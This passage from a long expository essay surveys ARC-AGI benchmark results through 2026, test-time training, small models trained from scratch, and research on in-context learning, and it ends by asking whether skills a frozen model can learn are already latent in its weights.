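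The rotated grids don't count as extra experience because they contain nothing new about the puzzle. They help because the developers know that a rule usually still holds when a grid is rotated or its colours are changed, and this knowledge is a prior. The model sees the same demonstrations as a person, yet it gained far more skill from them than it did with frozen weights, so test-time training does improve learning from few examples. It also required a model with extensive pretraining and a stock of ARC-like puzzles.

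### Reasoning, refinement and synthetic puzzles

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on the semi-private set. It scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples and 172 times the compute. ARC Prize first estimated that the six-sample run cost about $20 per puzzle. The model's weights stayed fixed during the test. OpenAI had trained o3 to write a long chain of reasoning before answering, and had also trained this version on three quarters of the public training puzzles.

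The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. It scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort and under 3% on ARC-AGI-2. People also find the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles harder, but by a much smaller margin. Much of o3's skill on the first benchmark evidently did not carry over to the second.

The top score on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2025 contest was 24%, at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle. ARC Prize lists NVARC as the winning team, ahead of the ARChitects with 16.5% and MindsAI with 12.6%. NVARC used a language model to generate many synthetic puzzles, trained a much smaller model on them, and added test-time training. The small model was cheap to run because most of the expense came before the test.

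ARC Prize (2025) attributed much of that year's progress to refinement loops. In one common form, a language model proposes a program for the puzzle, and a harness runs it on the demonstrations. If the output is wrong, the harness returns the errors and the model tries again. The best commercial model of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. A refinement loop that Poetiq built around another model scored 54% at about $30 a puzzle. Human testing had cost ARC Prize about $17 a puzzle.

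ARC Prize released the 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85%, the score required for the grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen's winning system scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), a press release from the winning side, gives the same figures and says that the system used open-source AI with no internet access. The system therefore did not depend on a commercial model during the test, though open-source models also undergo long pretraining. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the contest's computing limit as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

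### Small models trained from scratch

Some researchers have tested how much skill a system can get from the puzzles alone, without pretraining. Liao and Gu (2025) took this furthest in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* with CompressARC, a network of only 76,000 weights. It starts each puzzle with random weights and trains only on that puzzle, searching for the shortest description that reproduces all the visible grids. A short description has to use what the grids have in common, which tends to include the rule. The network then uses the description to fill in the missing output. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes on each with a gaming graphics card.

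CompressARC has priors. Liao and Gu designed its network to treat rotated, reflected and recoloured grids alike, so it does not have to discover those symmetries. Still, its score shows that a system can solve a substantial number of these puzzles without training on any others.

ARC Prize gave its top paper prize in 2025 to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More*. Her network has 7 million weights and improves its answer by repeatedly applying the same small set of calculations to it. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

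Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports nearly the same result at a very low price. He trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on the training puzzles and the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. Each puzzle had its own set of adjustable numbers, so the network could share what it learned across puzzles while keeping their rules separate. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde points out that every concept in the evaluation set also occurs in the training set, so the network mostly had to recombine familiar concepts rather than discover new ones.

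In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a program that uses no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the demonstrations, starting from hand-written detectors for the features in Chollet's core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Case and Danger compare this with the third-best contest score of 2025, though that score came from private puzzles, whose answers no entrant could study. When they combined their program with NVARC's, the combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, which suggests that the two methods solve partly different puzzles.

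By December 2026, a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, had scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, according to Faisal. This is higher than NVARC's winning score a year earlier. Systems without broad pretraining have improved quickly but remain far behind systems with it.

### Frontier models in 2026

The largest commercial models score close to the maximum on the puzzle benchmarks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. Some smaller models also score above 80% on ARC-AGI-2.

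In March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1% on the games, as The Decoder reported. GPT-5.5 reached 0.43% that spring at a cost of around $10,000. Alberto's July commentary, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% for that model.

These scores depend on the harness, the software that runs the model during the test. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model selects. Scores can be far higher with a harness that also preserves the model's reasoning between actions, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing scores from the two. The table uses Standard scores for ARC-AGI-3. The last three scores come from Faisal's account of the December results.

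| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 (Standard harness) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, reported December 2026 | 91.3% | 49.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, reported December 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, reported December 2026 | 93.8% | 81.2% |

All six models score between 90% and 96% on ARC-AGI-2, but their ARC-AGI-3 scores range from 7.8% to 81.2%. A high score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles is therefore a poor guide to how efficiently a model learns the games in ARC-AGI-3. Part of the gap in July came from the software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet in effect conceded that the official setup had put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage.

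Recordings of the games help explain the early failures. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, researchers wrote a correct strategy for each public game and used AI coding tools to compare it with the models' written reasoning. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the results from 160 runs. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined these facts to work out that it had to line up the container before pouring.

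The models also misidentified new games as ones in their training data, such as Tetris or Frogger. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks, and wasted actions as a result. Prior knowledge made the models perform worse on these games, which Chollet's formula can't represent because it includes only information that helps.

By September, ARC Prize was reporting quite different behaviour from GPT-6 Astra. The model wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. It scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, for $48,090, and 62.7% at maximum effort, for $26,098. The extra reasoning saved money because the model needed fewer actions and therefore fewer calls to the system.

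### Which kind of efficiency improved

"Efficiency" in discussions of ARC can refer to demonstrations, actions, money or pretraining data, and a result that uses less of one often uses more of another. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 fix the number of demonstrations, so progress on them means getting more right answers from the same number of demonstrations rather than using fewer.

| Result | What improved | What it relied on |
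|---|---|---|
| Program search, 2020 | Correct answers from the same demonstrations, without pretraining | 142 hand-written operations |
| Test-time training, 2024 | Correct answers from the same demonstrations | Pretraining, similar puzzles, extra computing for each puzzle |
| o3, 2024 | Correct answers from the same demonstrations | Pretraining, public ARC puzzles, a great deal of money |
| NVARC, 2025 | Money per puzzle | A large stock of synthetic puzzles |
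| CompressARC, 2025 | Pretraining data, reduced to none | Symmetries built into the network; a lower score |
| Vakde, 2026 | Money and pretraining data | Training puzzles that share the test's concepts |
| Case and Danger, 2026 | Money and pretraining data | Hand-written feature detectors |
| Frontier models on ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | Actions | Vast pretraining; tens of thousands of dollars for Astra's run |

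ARC Prize plots scores against cost per task and treats cost as a key measure of efficiency. Cost is easy to check, and it reveals brute force that the formula doesn't capture. But it falls when chips get cheaper or a company cuts its prices, and it leaves out whatever the developers spent before the test. For example, NVARC's 20 cents per task does not include the cost of generating the synthetic puzzles.

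The results on pretraining data bear most directly on the disagreement about fluid ability. A frontier model that scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2 and Vakde's network, which scored 7%, both received a few demonstrations per puzzle. The frontier model made far better use of them, but if its pretraining counts as experience, Vakde's network may have learned more per unit of relevant information. Nobody can settle this without knowing how much of the pretraining text is relevant to coloured grids.

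### What the high scores mean

Some researchers read the scores as a real gain in fluid ability. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not, but that it still failed some very easy puzzles and was not artificial general intelligence. The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 support this reading more than the puzzles do, because a model that finishes an unexplained game in about as many actions as a capable person must have learned a good deal about that game while playing it. On the Standard harness, the best score rose from below 1% to 81.2% in about nine months.

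In its 2025 analysis, ARC Prize itself warned of a new kind of overfitting that depends on a model's knowledge. Overfitting ordinarily means matching the training examples so closely that performance on new ones suffers. ARC Prize was concerned that training data contained so much ARC-like material that even hidden puzzles were no longer unfamiliar. Its example was Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the grids as numbers, and the prompt did not mention ARC or say which colour each number stood for, yet the model used ARC's colour code correctly in its reasoning.

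The example shows that the model had absorbed a good deal about the benchmark. It does not prove that the model's answers came from memory, because knowing the colour code does not reveal the rule of a hidden puzzle. Any of that knowledge that helps with a puzzle counts as a prior and reduces the credit for solving it. The fall from above 90% on the puzzles to 7.8% on the games fits the explanation that prior knowledge helped with the puzzles. It would also be expected if exploring and remembering are separate abilities that the puzzles never tested.

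The later recovery on ARC-AGI-3 is just as hard to interpret. ARC Prize published some of the games as demonstrations, and companies could have trained their models on many imitations, but they have not disclosed enough about their training data for outsiders to tell. Even a model trained this way would have to discover the controls and goal of each new game. The training could have taught it how to explore, which Chollet would count as intelligence, or common game mechanics, which he would count as knowledge.

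In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud offer a different explanation. They argue that ARC puzzles are a special type of problem that a system can solve by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations. This is possible because the system can test each candidate rule on the demonstrations before it answers. Few real-world problems come with such a check, and most have no known list of suitable operations. Pfister and Jud conclude that o3 achieved its score through computing power and that its method cannot lead to general intelligence.

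Their description fits Wind's 2020 program exactly. It is less certain for o3, because OpenAI did not publish how the model works, and generating 1,024 samples of reasoning is not the same as searching blindly through operations. People also build new rules from operations they already know, so the objection depends on how many combinations a system has to try and who supplied the operations. o3 scored 75.7% with only six samples, though each sample could contain many trials.

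ARC-AGI-3 partly addresses the objection. Its games have no demonstrations to check a rule against, and trying things out takes actions, which sharply lower the score because of the squared penalty. A model can still try many plans in its reasoning once it understands the game well. But it must first work out how the game behaves from a small number of observations, and it can't determine from a list of operations alone which ones the game uses.

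*Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger et al., 2025) examined whether models' correct answers came from the intended rules. It used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles grouped by the concept they test, such as "inside and outside". Models had to give both the output grid and the rule in words, and the researchers judged whether each rule expressed the concept the puzzle's designer intended. When the grids were presented as text, the best models matched human accuracy, but their rules captured the intended concept much less often than people's did. Many of the models' rules relied on surface features that happened to give the right answer.

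Accuracy alone therefore overstated how well those models understood the concepts. When the grids were given as images, accuracy understated it, because the models got far fewer answers right yet often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it.

One reply is that a model's stated rule may not be the one that produced its answer. Another is that an unintended rule can still be a good one, since three demonstrations rarely determine a rule completely, and the designer's rule is no more correct than another that also gives the right output. But most ARC puzzles have only one test grid, and a shortcut that works on it might fail on another. Games in ARC-AGI-3 have several levels, and the later ones require deeper understanding and count more toward the score. A player who passes the first level with the wrong idea of the game will probably need extra actions on later levels.

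## Can a model acquire a skill while its weights stay fixed?

A language model's weights stay fixed while it works out an unexplained ARC-AGI-3 game, so what it learns about the game has to be in the numbers it calculates as it reads its prompt. Researchers have studied this kind of learning most closely in small networks, which they can compare with the best possible learner.

### How a fixed network can learn

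Most language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer calculates lists of numbers, including a query, a key and a value. An operation called attention compares the current token's query with each earlier token's key. The closer the match, the more of the earlier token's value it adds to the current calculation. The weights fix how the network calculates queries, keys and values, but the resulting lists also depend on the prompt and accumulate as it gets longer.

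The weights can therefore hold a procedure for learning, while the lists hold what the network has learned. Similarly, a spreadsheet that fits a straight line to data produces a new line when someone types in new points, even though its formulas never change. A person wrote those formulas, but a network has to acquire its procedure in training.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, tested whether training can produce such a procedure. They used linear functions, which multiply each number in the input by a fixed coefficient and add up the results. If the hidden coefficients are 3 and −2, the input (1, 0) gives 3 and (0, 1) gives −2. From those two examples, a learner can work out that (2, 1) gives 4.

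Their functions had 20 inputs. For each training prompt, a program picked 20 random coefficients and a series of random inputs, then calculated the outputs. The network, a transformer with 9.5 million weights, had to predict each output from the examples before it. Its weights started out random, and it never trained on text. Training covered 32 million sets of coefficients, over 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network prompts made from new coefficients.

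They compared it with least squares, the standard method, which picks the coefficients that best fit the examples and prefers small ones when several sets fit equally well. No method does better on this problem. If we scale the error so that always answering zero scores 1, the expected error of least squares after $k$ examples is:

$$1 - \frac{k}{20} \quad \text{for } k \le 20$$

Each example removes a twentieth of the initial error, so the error falls to 0.5 after 10 examples and to zero after 20. The transformer's error was comparable at every number of examples, reaching 0.02 after 20 and 0.0006 after 40.

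Memorization can't explain this result. If the network had used the closest match among its 32 million training sets, its error would have been about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a network on only 10,000 sets. Using the closest match among those would give an error of about 0.5, but this network did about as well as the first.

They trained other networks on more complicated functions. One outperformed standard tree-learning algorithms at learning decision trees from 100 examples. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The comparison favours the network, because it had trained on trees of this kind. The network for linear functions had the same advantage. It had to learn new coefficients from each prompt, but it started with a prior that the function would be linear.

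### Recognising a task and learning one

Prompts usually give language models familiar tasks, so a model may do better after a few examples only because it recognizes the task. Early evidence suggested this. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones, so that a positive film review might be labeled "negative". They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on up to 26 datasets each. The random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

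Other changes to the prompt lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences reduced the scores of several of the models by 3 to 16 points. Using more than 8 examples helped little, even with correct labels. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing what kinds of text and label to expect.

Jerry Wei and colleagues soon found a different pattern in larger models. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), they reversed the labels in the examples but scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the reversed examples should score below 50% on a two-way choice. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with every label reversed. If it had reversed all its answers, it would have scored 9.7%. Small models mostly kept giving their usual answers, and even the largest of the original GPT-3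 models fell only to about chance.

The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no connection to the task. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost a good deal. Instruction tuning, which is post-training on tasks phrased as instructions, made the models better at learning new labels but worse at overriding the meanings of old ones. It raised the accuracy of Google's smallest PaLM model by 9.6 points with the meaningless labels. With reversed labels, the tuned models never fell below chance, whereas the untuned ones went as low as 31%.

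Pan and colleagues designed three kinds of prompt to measure recognition and learning separately. They used 16 datasets and models with 350 million to 175 billion weights. For the third kind, they reassigned the symbols for every prompt and removed any wording that gave away the task.

| Labels in the prompt | What can help the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Recognition and learning | Best overall |
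| Random | Recognition | Roughly the same for all model sizes and numbers of examples |
| Arbitrary symbols | Learning | Poor in small models; rises with model size and, in large models, with more examples |

Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points after 8 examples with random labels. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary symbols as with correct labels. Pan and colleagues point out that Min and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models with 13 billion weights or fewer, which showed little task learning.

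These tests require little learning. A model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones needs only one bit of information to learn that the labels are swapped. On Chollet's measure, its priors supply almost all of the solution. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might handle even the arbitrary symbols by matching the examples to concepts it learned in pretraining, which could count as an advanced form of recognition.

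Later work supports the distinction between task recognition and task learning. Attention in a transformer runs in parallel units called heads, and *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identified different heads for the two abilities. Task recognition collapsed when the researchers removed the recognition heads, while removing the learning heads mainly lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

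The claim that only large models can override old meanings is less certain. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot learn reversed labels, and cites evidence that they struggle even with hundreds of examples. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested, including two with under 1.5 billion weights, learned reversed labels on one group of tasks. The size a model needs probably depends on its design and the task. Even when old meanings don't prevent learning, they slow it down. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with normal ones, even with the longest prompts it tried.

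*CL-bench* (2026) requires models to learn much more than a new label. It has 500 documents containing knowledge that models should not have from pretraining, and 1,899 tasks that require that knowledge. The best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, though stronger models have come out since. A failure doesn't show whether the model didn't learn the new knowledge or didn't apply it correctly.

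### Variety in the pretraining tasks

The network that Garg and colleagues trained learned a general procedure, but a network can also do well in training by memorising its tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) investigated what determines whether a network memorises or generalises. They used linear functions with 8 inputs, up to 16 examples per prompt, and noise in the outputs. Each training prompt used one of $M$ fixed sets of coefficients, and they varied $M$.

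They compared the trained networks with two ideal methods. The first assumes that the task is one of the $M$ known ones, and takes a weighted average of their coefficients:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}\left(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\right)^2\right)$$

Here $w^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th known set of coefficients, $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the input and output of example $j$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Known sets that fit the examples better get more weight. The second method, ridge regression, ignores the known sets and estimates the coefficients from the examples, with a slight pull towards zero:

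$$\hat{w} = \left(X^{\mathsf{T}}X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}X^{\mathsf{T}}y$$

The rows of $X$ are the example inputs, $y$ lists their outputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose there is one input, the known coefficients are 1 and −1, and the true coefficient is 2. The examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiments. The first method chooses 1, which fits badly but much better than −1. Ridge regression gives 10/5.25, or about 1.9. For an input of 3, the true output is 6, the first method predicts 3, and ridge regression predicts about 5.7. More examples would bring ridge regression closer to 2, but the first method would stay at 1.

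With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the networks behaved like the known-task method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training data from the same tasks moved a network towards the known-task method below this threshold and towards ridge regression above it. In both cases, the known-task method would have achieved the best possible training score, and the networks above the threshold could solve new tasks because they fell short of that score.

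The threshold depends on the network and its training. Raventós and colleagues found that larger networks needed more tasks to reach it, and that weight decay, a training technique that keeps weights small, lowered it. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that a similar transition occurs when the pretraining tasks follow a pattern, and that it does not depend on the tasks used for testing. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured task variety by something other than the number of tasks. They found a transition from networks that learn only within the range of their pretraining tasks to networks that learn across the whole space of possible tasks.

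Researchers disagree about whether a network above the threshold will eventually memorise its training tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that such networks keep getting closer to the known-task method as training continues, and suggests that they would probably end up memorising at any of the levels of variety it examined. In another simplified setting, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds instead that the training time needed to memorise grows without limit as the number of tasks approaches a critical level, estimated at about 7,000. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives both kinds of behaviour mathematically. The error on test prompts rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

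A network pretrained on enough different tasks can learn new ones, at least for a long stretch of training. This threshold is hard to apply to language models because nobody knows how to count the tasks in a large body of text. The same model could be above the threshold for one kind of task and below it for another.

### Learning by trial and error

In all these experiments, someone gave the network correct or deliberately altered examples. A reinforcement learner instead has to produce its own experience by trying actions and receiving rewards. AlphaZero learned this way, and its weights changed as it learned. In-context reinforcement learning keeps the weights fixed and puts the record of earlier actions and rewards in the prompt.

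Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to acquire skills while its weights stay fixed after training. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved its whole history on each, from poor early attempts to expert performance. They then trained the transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Because the algorithm improved over the course of each history, the transformer could predict its actions well only by modeling how the algorithm improved.

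In one test, the transformer had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door on a 9-by-9 grid. The training histories covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of key and door positions. On mostly new combinations, the transformer improved over repeated attempts until it was close to optimal, without any change to its weights. It also needed fewer steps than the algorithm whose histories it had trained on.

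The researchers trained a second transformer, with the same design as the first, only on records of expert play. It failed to improve with practice in most of the environments. Since the designs matched, the difference came from the training records. Expert records were enough to teach the transformer a skill, but to improve with practice it needed records of learning.

The new tasks were still very similar to the old ones. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to get broader transfer from a language model. Their method, ORBIT, gives a model three attempts at the same game and keeps the earlier attempts in the prompt. During training, the reward is the number of attempts that succeed, so using the first attempt to gather information can increase the reward. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion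 weights, on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and Blackjack. They then froze the weights and tested the model on two other games, a maze and the code-breaking Mastermind.

| Success on the third attempt | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 22% | 27% |
| Trained to win single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| Trained with ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

The ORBIT model improved with each attempt, while the model trained on single attempts soon levelled off or got worse. Mastermind was partly familiar to the ORBIT model because it had trained on Wordle, a similar game that also gives feedback on guesses at a hidden sequence. But the single-attempt model had trained on Wordle too, and it did worse at Mastermind than the original model, so ORBIT's advantage there must come from training across attempts.

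Some researchers claim that language models can acquire a skill while their weights stay fixed, without special training. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models their earlier answers with a numerical score for each, and the answers improved as this record grew. They concluded that reinforcement learning emerges while the model is in use.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether the scores caused the improvement. They had a model make repeated attempts at programming problems and at a text game based on school science. When they reversed the scores, made them random or left them out, the model improved almost as much as it did with true scores. They also gave six models fixed sets of earlier attempts at programming problems. In 213 of 360 pairings of model and problem, the model did no better than it did without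 the attempts. In another 133, it improved, but did at least as well with random or reversed scores. It improved more with the true scores than with either kind of false score in only 14.

The models were mostly imitating the attempts in the prompt. When the prompt included the stored attempts, 34.3% of one model's programs matched one of them, compared with 16.3% that matched by coincidence when the prompt left them out. The rate was still about 27% when every attempt was labelled a failure.

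These results undermine Song and colleagues' claim for models of this kind, but not the results for Algorithm Distillation or ORBIT, which train a network to learn from its own attempts. Kwon and colleagues also tested only small and medium-sized models. Following reversed labels was easier for large models, so learning from scores may also be easier for them.

### What the learning curve adds

To judge how well a model acquires a skill, we have to look at how much its score rises with each example or attempt, rather than at its final score. Suppose two models reach 90% after 16 examples, but the first scored 88% with no examples and the second scored 50%. The first model gained 2 points from the examples and the second gained 40.

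The shape of the curve can also help distinguish recognizing a task from learning one. Recognition tends to produce an early jump and then a flat line, because a few examples are enough to identify a familiar task. Min and colleagues saw little improvement after eight examples. Learning a more complicated rule usually takes longer, and the curve keeps rising as long as the examples add information. But an easy rule can also produce an early jump, and Kwon and colleagues got rising curves with false scores. A rising curve is much better evidence of learning if it flattens when researchers remove the information the model is supposed to learn from.

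Lin and colleagues evaluate learning over several attempts with a quantity called regret. It is the difference between the best total score a player could expect over $T$ attempts and the total it actually expects:

$$\operatorname{Reg}_T = T \cdot J^{\star} - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{e=1}^{T} G^{(e)}\right]$$

$J^{\star}$ is the best expected score for one attempt, and $G^{(e)}$ is the player's score on attempt $e$. If $J^{\star}$ is 1, a player with success rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 over three attempts has a regret of 1.5. So does a player who succeeds half the time on every attempt, though only the first player improved. Regret measures the total score lost by not knowing the game, so it needs to be read together with the score for each attempt.

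A model's learning curve can also change as the prompt gets longer. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, compared transformers with an ideal learner in simplified settings. The transformers used their first examples about as efficiently as the ideal learner but became much less efficient in long prompts. A steep rise in performance over ten examples is therefore weak evidence about what a model would learn from a thousand.

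### Limits of learning from a prompt

With its weights fixed, a model can learn only from what fits in its context window, the maximum text it can process at once. Laskin and colleagues found that their transformer needed a context spanning two to four attempts to learn a near-optimal procedure. Lin and colleagues allowed only three attempts per game because their model's window held 32,768 tokens. Many real tasks take far longer than a nine-move maze.

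One way round this is to summarise the earlier part of a long task and continue from the summary. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained models to work this way. One of them, GLM-4.5-Air, then solved 66.4% of the software repair problems in SWE-bench Verified, 6.6 points more than the same model with summaries but without the training. Summaries leave things out, though, and a detail that seemed unimportant early on may matter later.

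A model loses what it learned from a prompt when the context ends, unless a harness saves notes and adds them to the next prompt. Those notes take up part of the context window every time. Test-time training could make a skill last, but only if the developers keep the changed weights.

The more basic limit is that the learning procedure comes from training and stays fixed along with the weights. If pretraining produces a procedure that only chooses among known tasks, more examples of a new task will only make the network favor the nearest wrong one more strongly, as in the case with coefficients of 1 and −1. A network with a more general procedure can acquire skills it never trained on, but only of the kinds its procedure can handle, which raises the question of whether those skills were in some sense already in the network.

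## If the learning procedure is in the weights, is every skill it can learn already there?

According to one argument, a prompt can only bring out what the weights already contain. A frozen model calculates its response from its weights and the prompt, so the weights determine in advance how it would respond to every possible prompt. If some prompt gets the model to translate Basque, the model could translate Basque all along. Researchers call such an ability a latent capability, meaning something a model can do under suitable conditions but doesn't do by default. Elicitation is changing prompts, tools or training to make a model show what it can do.

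Models often pick tokens at random, but this doesn't affect the argument, because the weights and the prompt still fix the probabilities.

The "superficial alignment hypothesis" is a similar but milder claim about post-training. It originally stated that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*). Evidence about particular models could refute this hypothesis, whereas the argument from fixed weights doesn't depend on evidence and applies equally to a good model, a bad one and a network with random weights.

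### What else the argument would prove

The same reasoning applies to systems that everyone agrees can learn. If we fix the random numbers that AlphaZero's training program draws, the program determines every move of the finished player before the first practice game. The reasoning would then imply that the untrained system could already play chess at champion level, and that its billion or so training examples only revealed this ability. It would also imply that no computer program can learn anything, whether or not its weights change.

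An ordinary computer can run any program that fits in its memory, and its circuits determine what it would do with each one. By the same reasoning, it would "latently" hold every such program, including those nobody has written yet. A program that gets every film review wrong would be "in" the machine just as much as one that sorts them correctly.

A transformer can be universal in this way too, at least in theory. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that a single transformer with fixed weights can compute any function that a computer can, given the right prompt. They designed a simple machine with two endless tapes of zeros and ones. Its instructions move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the digit at the current position, or halt. The prompt lists a program's instructions, and the transformer carries them out one at a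 time, writing each step into its output. It uses this record to work out the state of the tapes and the next instruction. The scheme uses 23 distinct tokens.

Qiu and colleagues built this transformer by hand rather than training it. Their proof assumes exact arithmetic, a simplified form of attention that considers only the closest matches, and an output as long as the program needs. The numerical precision must also grow slowly with the running time. The proof shows that fixed weights can be compatible with every computable skill, but no commercial model meets these conditions, so it doesn't show that one could compute everything.

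Qiu and colleagues also explain that such a network cannot have memorised all those skills, because there are infinitely many computable functions and the network has a finite number of weights. Its weights contain a procedure for following instructions, which it applies to the program in the prompt.

### Counting the information

We can distinguish a prompt that selects a skill from one that supplies it by counting how much information about the task the prompt has to provide. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and choosing among $m$ of them takes $\log_2 m$ bits. A prompt therefore needs about 10 bits to pick one of 1,000 equally likely tasks stored in a model.

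Now suppose someone freezes a model and then tosses a coin 500 times to label 500 items "yes" or "no". There are $2^{500}$ possible labellings, and because the weights were fixed before the tosses, they can make the right one more likely only by luck. A prompt must supply 500 bits to specify it. There are only $2^{490}$ prompts of 490 bits, so they could produce at most one labelling in 1,024. Getting 90% of the labels right still takes about 266 bits on average. If the model does this well after reading the list of labels, most of the information it needed came from the prompt.

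Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use both kinds of count to study whether fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, elicits a capability or teaches one. They also show why a list of coin tosses is a poor example of a skill, since learning the first 500 labels doesn't help with item 501. Their measure, excess description length, leaves out this kind of memorisation:

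$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the number of bits needed to communicate the $i$-th label to someone with an identical copy of the model, trained on the labels so far. The more probable the model rated the label, the fewer bits it takes. $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average number of bits for a new label once training is over. For 500 coin tosses, the sum is about 500 bits and each new label still takes one bit, so the result is 500 − 500 = 0. If 100 labels that follow a rule take 40 bits in total, and each new one then takes only 0.1 bits, the result is 40 − 100 × 0.1 = 30 bits of information that carries over to new cases.

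The same accounting also applies to prompts. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) measures both learning from a prompt and fine-tuning in bits, and separates the bits a model stores from the bits it uses.

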